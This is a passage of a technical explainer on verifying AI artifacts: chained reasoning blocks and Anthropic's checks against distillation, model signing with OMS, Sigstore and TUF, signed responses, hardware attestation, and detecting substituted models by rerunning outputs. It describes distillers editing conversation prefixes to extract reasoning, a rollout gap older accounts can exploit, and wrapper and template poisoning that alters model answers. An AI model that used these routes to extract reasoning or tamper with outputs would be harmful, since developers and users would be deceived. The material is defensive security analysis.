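link(n+1) = H(account ‖ session ‖ H(reasoning(n) ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

If somebody moves block 7 from one conversation to another, the link doesn't match because block 6's reasoning is missing. The researchers accept that a customer could still replay the whole conversation in order, but they argue that the chain makes large-scale extraction harder because a single captured block is no longer enough.

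The formula has two gaps. It includes the earlier reasoning but not the user's messages, so it would not by itself detect a rewritten question. It also protects the first block in a conversation least, because that block has no predecessor. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers suggest having the tag cover the exact prompt and preceding conversation. That would close both gaps, but they warn that it could invalidate genuine blocks when a client shortens the conversation history or changes model.

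Clients often shorten sessions because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose a session has 100 blocks and the client deletes blocks 41 to 60. If every block must follow its exact predecessor, block 61 fails verification, and repairing the chain means recalculating every link after it. The researchers would accept a weaker guarantee, that the remaining blocks are in their original order. They would have the provider keep the root of a hash tree for each session, so that it could still verify any unbroken run of blocks. The provider would then have to store data, but only a few short hashes.

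Single acceptance fits these products badly for the same reasons as a strict counter. It would reject ordinary resending and branching, and the same appendix says a good design should allow branching.

None of these changes can protect blocks that people have already published, because those blocks contain no account or session to check. The researchers therefore recommend retiring the old keys and refusing every block made with them. Honest customers would also lose the reasoning in their old conversations unless the provider first gave them time to have their blocks reissued.

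Providers could avoid most of this by storing the reasoning themselves and giving the client only a random reference number, but that takes storage and complicates the service. Anthropic began testing a similar feature, called message threads, in November 2026. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, the server keeps the conversation and the client sends only its new messages. Anthropic offers the feature to make requests smaller and faster. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, which is too soon for threads to replace reasoning blocks altogether.

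### What Anthropic now checks

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the company's current approach and gives distillation as the main reason for it. People running large distillation campaigns, often through thousands of fake accounts, had been changing the earlier part of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. For its newer models, Anthropic therefore checks more than whether a reasoning block is intact.

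One check restricts which models can read a block of hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, these two models can read each other's blocks and those of other Claude models, but no other model can read theirs. Customers therefore keep their earlier reasoning when they upgrade, but lose the newer models' reasoning if they move back to an older model. Panfilov and colleagues had suggested refusing every block from a different model version. Anthropic's one-way rule is more convenient and still keeps the reasoning of its most capable models away from models with weaker safeguards.

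A second check covers the preceding conversation, which Anthropic calls the prefix. It includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools the model may use, and every message before the block. Anthropic wants to prevent anyone from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly hostile, set. Unlike the researchers' hash chain, this check covers the visible text and protects the first block.

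Each block also records the reasoning block before it. A client may delete blocks from the start of the history but not from the middle. In a conversation with five blocks, removing the first two leaves the other three valid, but removing only the third invalidates the fourth and fifth. Anthropic's rule thus allows the most common kind of shortening, but it is stricter than the guarantee the researchers were willing to accept.

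Some models also accept a block only from the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation. Anthropic says this check keeps a leaked transcript from exposing private information and makes it harder for banned distillers to keep using their collected transcripts from a new account.

If a check fails because the model or account is wrong, the server removes the block and continues with the request. If it fails because the preceding conversation has changed, the server rejects the request by default, though the developer can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead. Anthropic doesn't charge for removed blocks, but the model may then use more tokens to redo the reasoning.

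### The rollout, and the accounts it leaves out

Anthropic introduced the checks model by model. For several models, it applied the conversation check only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Conversation check, newer accounts | Conversation check, older accounts | Account check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Yes | No | No |
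| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of customers at the same time as Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 had the model check, but Anthropic did not run the conversation check on it.

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. This spared established customers a sudden failure but left a large gap. On Fable 5.1, for instance, an older account can still edit the conversation before a block, and the block reaches the model unchanged unless the account's owner has opted into the check. Anthropic can report the mismatch to the developer, who can then find and fix such edits in advance. A distiller with an old account, whether their own or stolen, could keep making these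 edits on the affected models until Anthropic extends the check to older accounts or retires the models.

The account check applies only to blocks that the newer models produce, so it doesn't cover the transcripts that Panfilov and colleagues collected, all of which came from older models.

### How a deleted reminder breaks a conversation

The conversation check can catch honest developers out, because many agents edit their own history as they work. Suppose a developer's software adds the line "Keep your answer short" to the user's second message and deletes it two turns later so that reminders don't pile up. By then the conversation looks like this:

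- first user message, then block A and a reply
- second user message with the reminder, then block B and a reply
- third user message, then block C and a reply

The client now deletes the reminder, adds a fourth message and sends everything back. Block A is still valid because nothing before it has changed. Block B fails because the model produced it after reading a second message that included the reminder. Block C fails for the same reason, even though the third message has not changed.

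By default, the server rejects the whole request and reports block B as the first failure. Resending the same request will fail too. If the developer has chosen to remove failing blocks, the server keeps A and deletes B and C, so the model answers without the reasoning from the last two turns.

The simplest remedy is to leave the reminder in place. Anthropic also offers a type of message that stays in the history but is hidden from the model after the current turn, so the text being checked doesn't change. Updating the time in the system prompt is worse than deleting the reminder, because the system prompt comes before every block, so they all fail the check.

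The server checks the content the model read. If a conversation includes an image by its web address, the server compares the image data and ignores the address. The client can therefore use a new address for the same image without invalidating anything, but if the original address now leads to a newer screenshot, every later block becomes invalid.

Long conversations are harder to accommodate because many developers use their own software to summarise the old turns while keeping the recent ones word for word. The recent reasoning blocks then follow a summary instead of the original history. The developer can remove those blocks or let Anthropic's server write the summary. In September 2026, Anthropic added a signed summary that the client sends in place of the old messages, which can keep recent reasoning valid. Developers who use Anthropic's summaries lose some control over their conversation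 records and become more dependent on its tools.

### Can a client use a block only once?

The checks that Anthropic describes in these documents verify which model, account and conversation a reasoning block belongs to, but they don't limit how many times it can be sent back. Normal use depends on this, because Anthropic tells clients to return their reasoning blocks unchanged on every turn.

A customer can therefore resend a genuine conversation repeatedly, changing nothing except to add a different final message each time. The added message always passes the check, which covers only what came before each block. Panfilov and colleagues said their chain would not stop this replay of a whole conversation, and the remaining defence against it is the model not revealing its reasoning.

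Stricter rules are possible where a token is worth money. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, documents a credit that customers can claim when a Claude model refuses a request and they retry it on another model. To claim it, the customer must redeem a token within five minutes, on the platform that issued it, with the same system prompt, messages and tools as the refused request. Customers can retry a refused request immediately, so a short time limit is much less of a problem here than it would be in a chat.

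### When genuine blocks fail

Tighter checks can also cause more legitimate requests to fail. Some customers use Claude through several services, such as Anthropic's own, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. On 23 January 2026, months before the conversation and account checks, customers who did this began to get errors about an invalid signature in a thinking block (Anthropic's name for a reasoning block).

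Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), the public notice of the incident, advised customers not to mix traffic between the platforms, each of which worked normally on its own. Anthropic announced a fix at 07:32 UTC, a little under two and a half hours after saying it had identified the problem. The notice does not state what caused the problem.

Anthropic warned that, even after the fix, responses customers had received from one platform between midnight and 08:00 UTC might still cause errors if they later sent them to another. Affected customers could continue on the original platform, but that is little help to a company that keeps a second platform as a backup, because it would switch only when the first had stopped working.

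## How can a developer check that a checkpoint is the one it released?

A checkpoint is easier to authenticate than a conversation because nobody has a good reason to edit it after release. The developer can sign it once, and everyone who loads it can check the signature. The leading method is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard that engineers from Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others wrote for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. OMS reliably detects changed files, but it doesn't detect that a genuine release is out of date or authenticate a compressed copy. Few systems check the signatures automatically.

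### Hash, list, sign, check

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends OMS and explains how to use it. The process has four steps:

1. The signing program hashes every file in the checkpoint's folder, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer (which converts text into tokens).
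2. It writes each file's name and hash into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the weight files themselves don't change.
4. Before loading the checkpoint, the user's program checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the manifest. It rejects the checkpoint if any of them differ.

A single signature over the whole list of hashes is safer than one signature per file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, and every signature would still be valid. Because the list has a separate hash for each file, a computer can hash several files at once, and somebody who needs only one of the formats in a folder can check just those files. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of each file separately.

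### Three files and one change

Suppose a developer releases a checkpoint with three files. An intruder then edits tokenizer_config.json, which contains the template that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The new template tells the model to recommend a certain company's products. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the check gives:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on disk | Result |
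|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors (the weights) | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match |
| config.json | b204 | b204 | Match |
| tokenizer_config.json | 51fa | e98d | Mismatch |

The program rejects the whole checkpoint, even though the weights are genuine. If the intruder also writes the new hash, e98d, into the manifest, the hashes all match, but the developer's signature on the manifest no longer verifies.

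The intruder could then sign the new manifest with their own key. This signature would be valid, so the user also has to check who made it. To do that, the user needs to know the developer's public key or signing identity from a source the intruder doesn't control.

The intruder could also leave the three files unchanged and add a fourth. A program that checks only the listed files would miss it, and files in some model formats can run hidden code when loaded. CoSAI suggests that model hubs, the websites that host models for download, could reject folders containing files that the manifest doesn't list.

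### Lasting keys and Sigstore's temporary ones

With an ordinary key pair, the developer keeps one private key for months or years and publishes the matching public key, often inside a certificate that names the key's owner. This is simple and works without any outside service, but the developer must protect the private key for as long as people rely on it.

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, lets developers sign models without keeping a long-term signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process. The developer or the training system proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a temporary public key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, and the developer publishes proof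 of the log entry with the model.

People can still check the signature years later, after the certificate has expired, because the log entry is evidence that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. The log also lets a company look for signatures in its name that it didn't authorise. This helps only if somebody at the company watches the log, and it won't stop a rogue employee from signing a bad model.

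Sigstore suits public releases, where outsiders benefit from the log and the developer has no need for secrecy. For a private training checkpoint, a public log entry would reveal that the checkpoint exists, which identity signed it and when. The developer can instead run a private copy of Sigstore or use an ordinary key pair held by an internal signing service, and OMS supports both. A MAC would also work inside one company, but any server that could check a checkpoint could also forge its tag.

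### When to sign and when to check

CoSAI recommends signing a checkpoint as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change the weights in between. It also recommends checking the signature right after download and again just before loading the weights from disk into memory.

The second check matters because files can change after the first. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on groups of servers. A startup program downloads the weights to a disk area that other programs in the same deployment may be able to modify. If only the model server crashes and restarts, the startup program doesn't run again, and neither would a check placed in it.

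### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it signs each one just before publication. The signature therefore shows what NVIDIA published, but an outsider can't use it to rule out a change between training and publication. Customers check a model by downloading its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then running an open-source tool. Under NVIDIA's instructions, they download the certificate from the catalogue's own servers. An attacker who controlled those servers could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a cautious customer should save a copy of the certificate instead of downloading a new one each time.

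Google has worked on model signing with Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity and Sigstore. Uploaders don't have to learn anything new, which removes one of the main obstacles to signing. But developers can't use a signature made at upload to detect earlier tampering with the weights.

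It is less clear how many models are signed on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. When the signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that neither Kaggle nor Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three software registries before OMS existed. No comparable count of signed models seems to have appeared since.

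Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that NVIDIA and others were signing models, but operators still had to set up verification by hand. Red Hat distributes a tool that checks signatures on deployments an operator has labelled for it. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's own download program, and the proposal was still under review when he wrote. How often users verify their downloads is hard to measure because the check runs on their own machines.

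### How long checking takes

Hashing the weights takes nearly all the time, since the manifest is short and can be signed in milliseconds. Dhekne (2026) measured 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file and 3.3 seconds for a 1 GiB file using *Modelstamp*, a tool that checks a model file and the software around it before loading. At that rate, hashing the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take a little over seven minutes. Hashing 16 files at once could cut this to under half a minute if the disk were fast enough.

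Hashing a checkpoint adds the least time during the download, when the processor is mostly waiting for data. Kliukovkin found that this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas rereading the files afterwards to hash them added as much as 53%. Hashing during the download is better for the first check, but it can't detect later changes to the files on disk.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) is a research system designed to make the later check fast. It hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU), after they have reached its memory and just before the model runs. Thousands of small GPU programs hash 8,192-byte blocks of the weights at the same time, and Sentry combines the results in a hash tree. A model's layers are usually scattered around GPU memory. For GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, copying the layers into one place before hashing needed 8.6 GB of extra memory,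 while hashing them in place needed only 54 MB.

On a CPU, the same model took up to 26 seconds to hash. Sentry's best design was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU in most tests. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a hash function that is slow on ordinary processors. For SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions to speed up, the design was at most 30 times as fast as the CPU on the main test GPU and 52 times as fast on a data-centre GPU. Signing a single hash took about 9 milliseconds.

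These are good results, but 1.6 billion parameters is small for a current language model, and Sentry works only on NVIDIA's GPUs. The publisher must also use Sentry's hashing method, since a hash tree gives a different value from an ordinary hash of the file. When it signs, Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory alongside the weights. A developer could avoid exposing the key this way by sending only the hash to a separate signing service.

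### Attacks through unsigned templates

Some developers sign the weights but not the accompanying text files. An attacker can use those files to change a model's answers without changing the model. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) did this by altering the wrapper, a script that prepares prompts and formats answers, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper checked for a hidden marker in its own text and compared hashes with values in the configuration file. If both checks passed, it changed the model's answer, for example by adding a banner. Neither file looked suspicious by itself.

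The researchers tested 15 models. In the five they report in most detail, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence. When Sigstore signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper or configuration file, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. This drop is odd, because a signature on the weights can't detect a change to the wrapper. The paper attributes results below 100% to the way software displayed, parsed or filtered the answers, so the drop is weak evidence that partial signing helps.

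Signing the whole bundle blocks this attack, because the altered files no longer match the manifest. But the developer has to decide what belongs in the bundle. A wrapper often comes from a separate code repository, and an OMS signature on the model's folder won't cover it. Signing the whole bundle also doesn't help if the trusted signer supplies the malicious wrapper.

### Genuine checkpoints that are out of date

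Suppose a developer releases checkpoint A, discovers that a simple prompt disables its safety training, and replaces it with checkpoint B. An attacker who controls a download server can keep offering A. A's signature is still valid, because OMS requires file hashes and a signature but no expiry date. Sigstore's short-lived certificates don't prevent this, because Sigstore is designed to let people verify a signature after its certificate expires.

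A company running its own model can list the exact hash it expects in its deployment settings, a practice Kliukovkin calls digest pinning. The server will then reject A even though its signature is valid. Somebody has to update the setting at each release, which is reasonable for a company's own servers but not for thousands of outside users.

The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, handles the public case. The developer signs four kinds of file, and each has a version number and an expiry date:

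- The root file names the keys that may sign the other files.
- The targets file lists the approved downloads with their sizes and hashes.
- The snapshot file gives the current version number of the targets file.
- The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot and expires soon, often within a day, so the developer must keep signing new ones.

The user's software records the version number of each file it accepts, and rejects any later file that has a lower number or has expired. In the example, version 41 of the targets file lists checkpoint A, and version 42 removes A and lists B. If the attacker offers version 41 to a user whose software has already accepted version 42, the software rejects it.

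A new user has no saved version number, so they must rely on the expiry date to reject an old version. If timestamps last one day, the attacker can reuse the last timestamp for version 41 for at most a day after the developer signed it. This assumes that the user's clock is right. An intruder who restores an old copy of a user's saved version numbers can also get version 41 accepted again until its timestamp expires.

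TUF controls what an updater downloads, but it doesn't remove a copy of checkpoint A that is already on a disk. To avoid loading that copy, the loading software would have to check the current list each time it starts. On a server without an internet connection, the list will eventually expire, and the operator must then choose between stopping the service and running a checkpoint that may be obsolete.

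### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

Many people run modified copies of the files that the developer signed. Some run a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Others fine-tune the model, training it further on their own data. Either change gives the files new hashes, so the original signature fails as it would after tampering.

Whoever makes a quantised copy of a checkpoint can sign it, but the signature proves only who made the copy. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantiser can add a hidden behaviour and produce an equally valid signature. To show that the copy came from the developer's weights, somebody has to repeat the quantisation and get the same file.

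Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Of the 198 with suitable files, none recorded everything their method required to rebuild the file, partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler or processor used to produce it. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 repositories.

They also tried rebuilding eight files from four of the repositories. With only the published information, they reproduced one. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven on Intel-type processors and five on Arm processors.

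The missing details were the precision the publisher used for each part of the model and how the compiler handled arithmetic. Some processors can multiply and add in one operation and round the result once, while others round after each step. This tiny difference in rounding can change the scale the software chooses for a group of weights, and therefore the stored bytes. In a separate test of four formats, turning off the combined operation gave identical files on both types of processor. This had no measurable effect on quality for the one model and format checked.

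The files are often reproducible, and publishers could make checking much easier by recording a few more settings. They would also have to publish the calibration data file, because recalculating it from the same text can give a slightly different result. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one, the difference changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because it takes more computing power and involves more sources of variation. CoSAI advises signing every derived model and recording which model it came from. A developer that makes many variants may have to do a lot of hashing as a result. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes keeping a hash tree for each model, so the developer rehashes only the parts that changed.

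### Would a secure hub be enough?

Signing and checking checkpoints takes a good deal of work, and some engineers doubt that it's worthwhile. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) presents these skeptics' case before arguing against it. The skeptics point out that hubs and software registries already check publishers' logins, restrict who can change a file and keep records of changes. They think improving security at a few central sites is easier than persuading every publisher to sign and every user to check. If the hub is secure, they argue, a plain hash from its website should be enough to detect a damaged download.

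Kalu and Davis argue that signing is useful because files often travel beyond the hub, though they concede it can be redundant when somebody downloads directly from a well-protected one. A company may keep its own cache of popular models, a mirror site may copy them, or an employee may carry them on a disk to a network with no internet connection. A signature goes with the file, unlike the hub's login checks and records. A hub's security can also fail. Attackers broke into RubyGems, a registry for the Ruby programming language, in 2013, and a bug found in 2016 could have let somebody replace certain packages.

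The reply is convincing for any checkpoint that leaves the hub, but less so for signatures that depend on the hub's own accounts, as in the Kaggle prototype. An attacker who controlled Kaggle's login system could obtain a certificate in any user's name, although the transparency log would record that certificate.

### Signed records of training

Even if a company signs a model the moment training ends, the signature will cover any changes an insider made to the weights during training. Google acknowledges this in its announcement of the signing software, saying that users can trust the model if nobody has compromised the training systems. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged AI models inside ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

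Signed training records try to cover the earlier steps. CoSAI calls them provenance claims, and each one states that a named party made a certain output from certain inputs by a certain process. A simple chain might be:

- The data team signs a record that dataset D has hash d1.
- The training team signs a record with input d1 and output w1, the hash of the first checkpoint.
- The fine-tuning team signs a record with inputs w1 and d2, a second dataset's hash, and output w2, the hash of the released checkpoint.

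Anyone with the records can trace w2 back to d1. If somebody replaced the first checkpoint before fine-tuning, the hash in the fine-tuning record would not match w1, and the records would no longer link. If investigators later find planted text in dataset D, they can identify every model whose records include d1. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) propose a similar use of Sigstore in *Position*, so that publishers can prove properties of the datasets they used.

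A signed record can still be false, because the training team could list dataset D, train on something else, and still produce a valid signature. CoSAI accepts this and relies on reputation, since users can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. Atlas, a research system that Gan and Ghodsi describe, goes further by running the recording software inside protected hardware, which makes the software harder for the training team to tamper with.

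Sentry can help check that the training system loaded the dataset in the record. It hashes each batch of data as it enters the GPU and adds the hashes together, so the total stays the same if the system shuffles the data. In tests with small batches, this took 13% of the data-processing time for an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset.

Even if every record is true, the model may have learned a hidden behaviour from planted text that nobody noticed in dataset D. The developer has to look for that behaviour by examining the data and testing the model.

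## Does a signed answer prove which model produced it?

A signature on an answer proves that somebody with the private key signed those exact bytes, not which model produced them. The model's name is part of the signed text, and the signer can put any name there. If a company sells access to a large model but secretly sends some requests to a cheaper one, it can sign every answer with the large model's name, and every signature will be valid. Signing the checkpoint doesn't solve this, because customers can't see which file the server loaded.

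The worry is realistic. *AEX* cites an audit of 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models from well-known companies. These services appeared in 187 research papers, and about 46% of the endpoints the auditors tested failed a check of the model's identity.

To learn which model ran, a customer needs either trusted hardware that reports what software it is running or someone with the same weights who can rerun the request. Even so, Flores points out in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026) that a signed false claim leaves the customer with evidence.

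### What a signed response covers

EigenAI, a service that runs language models for developers, signs its responses. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* gives the signed message as four strings joined end to end:

blockchain network number ‖ model name ‖ prompt ‖ answer

Customers can look up the signer on the blockchain. EigenLabs states that a valid signature proves the model is authentic, but the signature alone proves only that the company named that model.

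The message also has no separators, which is the mistake McGrew warned about in associated data. Suppose a user asks "Can I eat this mushroom raw?" and the model answers "Never eat it raw." Somebody could move "Never" to the end of the prompt and present "eat it raw" as the answer. The joined string is the same, so the signature is still valid. The message doesn't include a time or a nonce either, so an intermediary could answer a repeated question with an old response and its genuine signature.

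Flores proposes a fuller set of fields, as does Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026). Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and neither is a standard. Sharif's draft had an expiry date of 2 October 2026.

| | EigenAI | *AEX* | Flores | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Text of the messages | Hash of the fields the client chooses | Hash of the whole request | Hash of the prompt |
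| Model | Name | No separate field | Name | Name, version and hash of the weights |
| Time | None | Optional | Required | Required |
| Against replay | None | Optional nonce from the client | Random number from the client | Nonce and a rising counter |

All four signatures cover the answer. The provider fills in Sharif's hash of the weights, just as it fills in the model's name, so the hash isn't strong evidence of which model produced the answer.

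Flores also recommends that providers name a fixed version of a model, since one product name may cover several.

### Signing an answer while the model is still writing it

Most chat services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, so the provider can't sign the whole answer before sending the first piece. Flores proposes that the provider send two signatures. The first arrives before any text and covers the provider's identity, the model's name and the request, so the client can reject the wrong provider or an unlisted model before it displays anything. The second arrives after the last piece and covers the whole answer. Only then can the client detect whether somebody changed the text on the way, and the user may already have read it. The client must also refuse any text that follows the final signature, or an attacker could add a paragraph that no signature covers.

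*AEX* lets the client check the answer as it arrives. It uses a hash chain that starts from the hash of the request and adds each numbered piece in turn, and the provider can sign the chain's current value at any point. If the provider signs after piece 30 and the connection drops after piece 40, the client can verify that the first 30 pieces are genuine and complete, but it can't verify the last 10.

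These checks take very little time. The AEX prototype ran on one computer with a simulated model, 20 times in each of five scenarios, and all 100 runs passed verification. The median time to verify a response ranged from 0.495 milliseconds for an ordinary answer to 1.491 milliseconds for a streamed answer that an intermediary had changed. A real service would add network delays, but a person waiting several seconds for an answer would not notice the time spent on verification.

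### Gateways that rewrite the request

Many companies route their employees' requests through a gateway, which may add standing instructions or remove personal details. The provider signs a hash of the request it received, so if the gateway changed the request, the hash won't match what the employee sent.

Flores would have the client report the mismatch but still accept the answer, since most such changes are harmless. This is sensible, but people at a company with a gateway would see the warning on every request and soon ignore it.

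*AEX* offers two alternatives. First, the client can choose which parts of the request the signature covers, including the absence of a certain field. A gateway could then add a tracking number without causing a mismatch, but adding a system prompt would cause one. Second, the gateway can sign a receipt that links the hash of the original request to the hash of the new one, so the client can see who changed it, but not whether the change was reasonable.

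A gateway can also sign a receipt for an answer it has edited, for instance to remove a customer's address. The client must then wait for the final signature before trusting any of the text, because the provider's earlier signatures covered the original wording. These signatures don't reveal instructions that the provider secretly adds on its own servers.

### Making a missing signature suspicious

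An attacker who can't forge a signature may remove it instead. If some providers sign their answers and others don't, the client can't tell whether a signature is missing because of an attack.

Email had the same problem. Mail systems can sign messages (DKIM) and publish a list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain (SPF). The domain's owner can also publish what receivers should do when those checks fail (DMARC). Flores adapts all three. A provider publishes its keys and approved addresses in a signed register, along with a policy of "all" or "none". Under "all", the provider promises to sign every response, so the client rejects any unsigned response attributed to it.

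The provider also publishes the policy, with a hash of its signing keys, in the public records of its internet domain. An attacker would therefore have to control both the register and the domain to add a false key. The client must stop using a copy of the register once that copy expires, and Flores recommends a lifetime of one hour.

Suppose a customer asks a reseller for model X, and the reseller uses the cheaper model Y from the same provider. If the provider signs every answer along with the model's name, the reseller can't remove the signature without arousing suspicion, and it can't forge one that names X. If it passes on the genuine signature, the customer sees the name Y. This catches a dishonest reseller, but a dishonest provider can still sign the name X on an answer from Y.

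### Tying the signing key to hardware

Hardware attestation can expose a provider that signs a false name. It uses a processor with a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. A typical design has four steps:

1. The processor hashes the serving software as it starts, much as DICE does for the early software on a device.
2. That software hashes the model's weights as it loads them, and creates a signing key that never leaves the protected area.
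3. The processor uses a key from its manufacturer to sign a statement, called a quote, that contains both hashes and the new public key.
4. The customer checks the quote, compares the hashes with published ones, and uses the public key to verify answers.

If the provider loads a different model, the hash of the weights changes and the customer can see the difference.

Sharif proposes a deployment record with most of these parts: the hash of the weights, the public key and a hardware quote. But the draft doesn't specify what the quote must cover, and its verification steps don't include checking the quote. A provider could therefore put a false hash of the weights next to a genuine quote, and the record would still pass verification.

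Even a complete design requires customers to trust the processor's manufacturer. Somebody also has to inspect the serving software, because a program that loaded the right weights but signed any text it received would still produce a valid attestation quote.

The manufacturer's key must also stay inside the processor, but researchers have extracted such keys. Foreshadow did this in 2018 by exploiting a flaw in Intel processors, and TEE.fail did it in 2025 by tapping the memory of newer Intel servers. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a quote for software that isn't running. TEE.fail needs physical access to the machine, but it is still a serious threat here because the provider that the customer wants to check often owns the machine.

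### Rerunning the answer

The other way to check the model is to run it again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this when the model's output is partly random.

In the most common method, the server adds a random number to the model's score for each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the token i with the largest value of score(i) + T × random(i)

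T is the temperature, which controls how much the random numbers matter. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them.

The checker needs the weights, the prompt, the settings, the seed and the answer. It runs the prompt and answer through the model together, which gives the scores for every position at once. This processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating an answer. The checker then adds the random numbers from the seed to the scores and compares its choice at each position with the token the provider sent.

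The two should agree everywhere, but computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. A computer that rounds to four digits after each step calculates (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1001. A server's order of calculation depends on its type of processor and on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times without using random numbers and produced 80 different answers. Special software can remove most of this variation, but only if the checker and the provider use the same hardware and programs.

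Rounding usually matters only when two tokens are almost tied. If the top two totals are 9.31 and 9.30, a tiny rounding error can reverse their order, so a mismatch means little. If they are 9.31 and 6.20, rounding is unlikely to explain a mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues therefore score each mismatch by the size of the gap between the totals and average the scores over many tokens.

### How often honest servers fail to match

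Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. They also tested whether they could detect cheating, using altered copies of three models. They measured success as the chance that a batch of text from an altered copy would look more suspicious than an honest batch, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three to check, a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits scored above 0.999 with only 300 tokens. Compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits is a milder change, and it took 3,000 tokens to reach 0.998. A copy run at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 scored only 0.77, even with 10,000 tokens, when the honest comparison included several types of hardware. With matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A different model should be easier to detect than any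 of these, because many more tokens would differ.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often four honest models failed to match when rerun:

| Model | Tokens that differed | Answers with at least one difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% |
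| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% |

A checker that demanded a perfect match would therefore reject most honest answers from three of the four models.

Customers can already try a simple version of the check on open-weight models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random numbers. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision model's, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference. A difference doesn't prove that a provider cheated, and a dishonest provider could pass the check by using the right model only when the temperature is zero.

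Customers have a harder time checking closed models because they don't have the weights. The developer can still check its own servers, or those of a cloud company that runs the model for it.

### How many answers to check

Nobody needs to rerun every answer. Suppose a provider sends 1,000 answers, 50 of them from a substitute model, and the checker selects each answer with a probability of 1%. The chance that the checker selects at least one substitute is

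1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

That chance is fairly good, given that the checker reruns only about 10 answers on average. Checking 5% of the answers raises it to 92%. The chance also rises as the provider sends more answers. If it continues at the same rate for 10,000 answers, a 1% check has a 99% chance of selecting at least one of the 500 substitutes.

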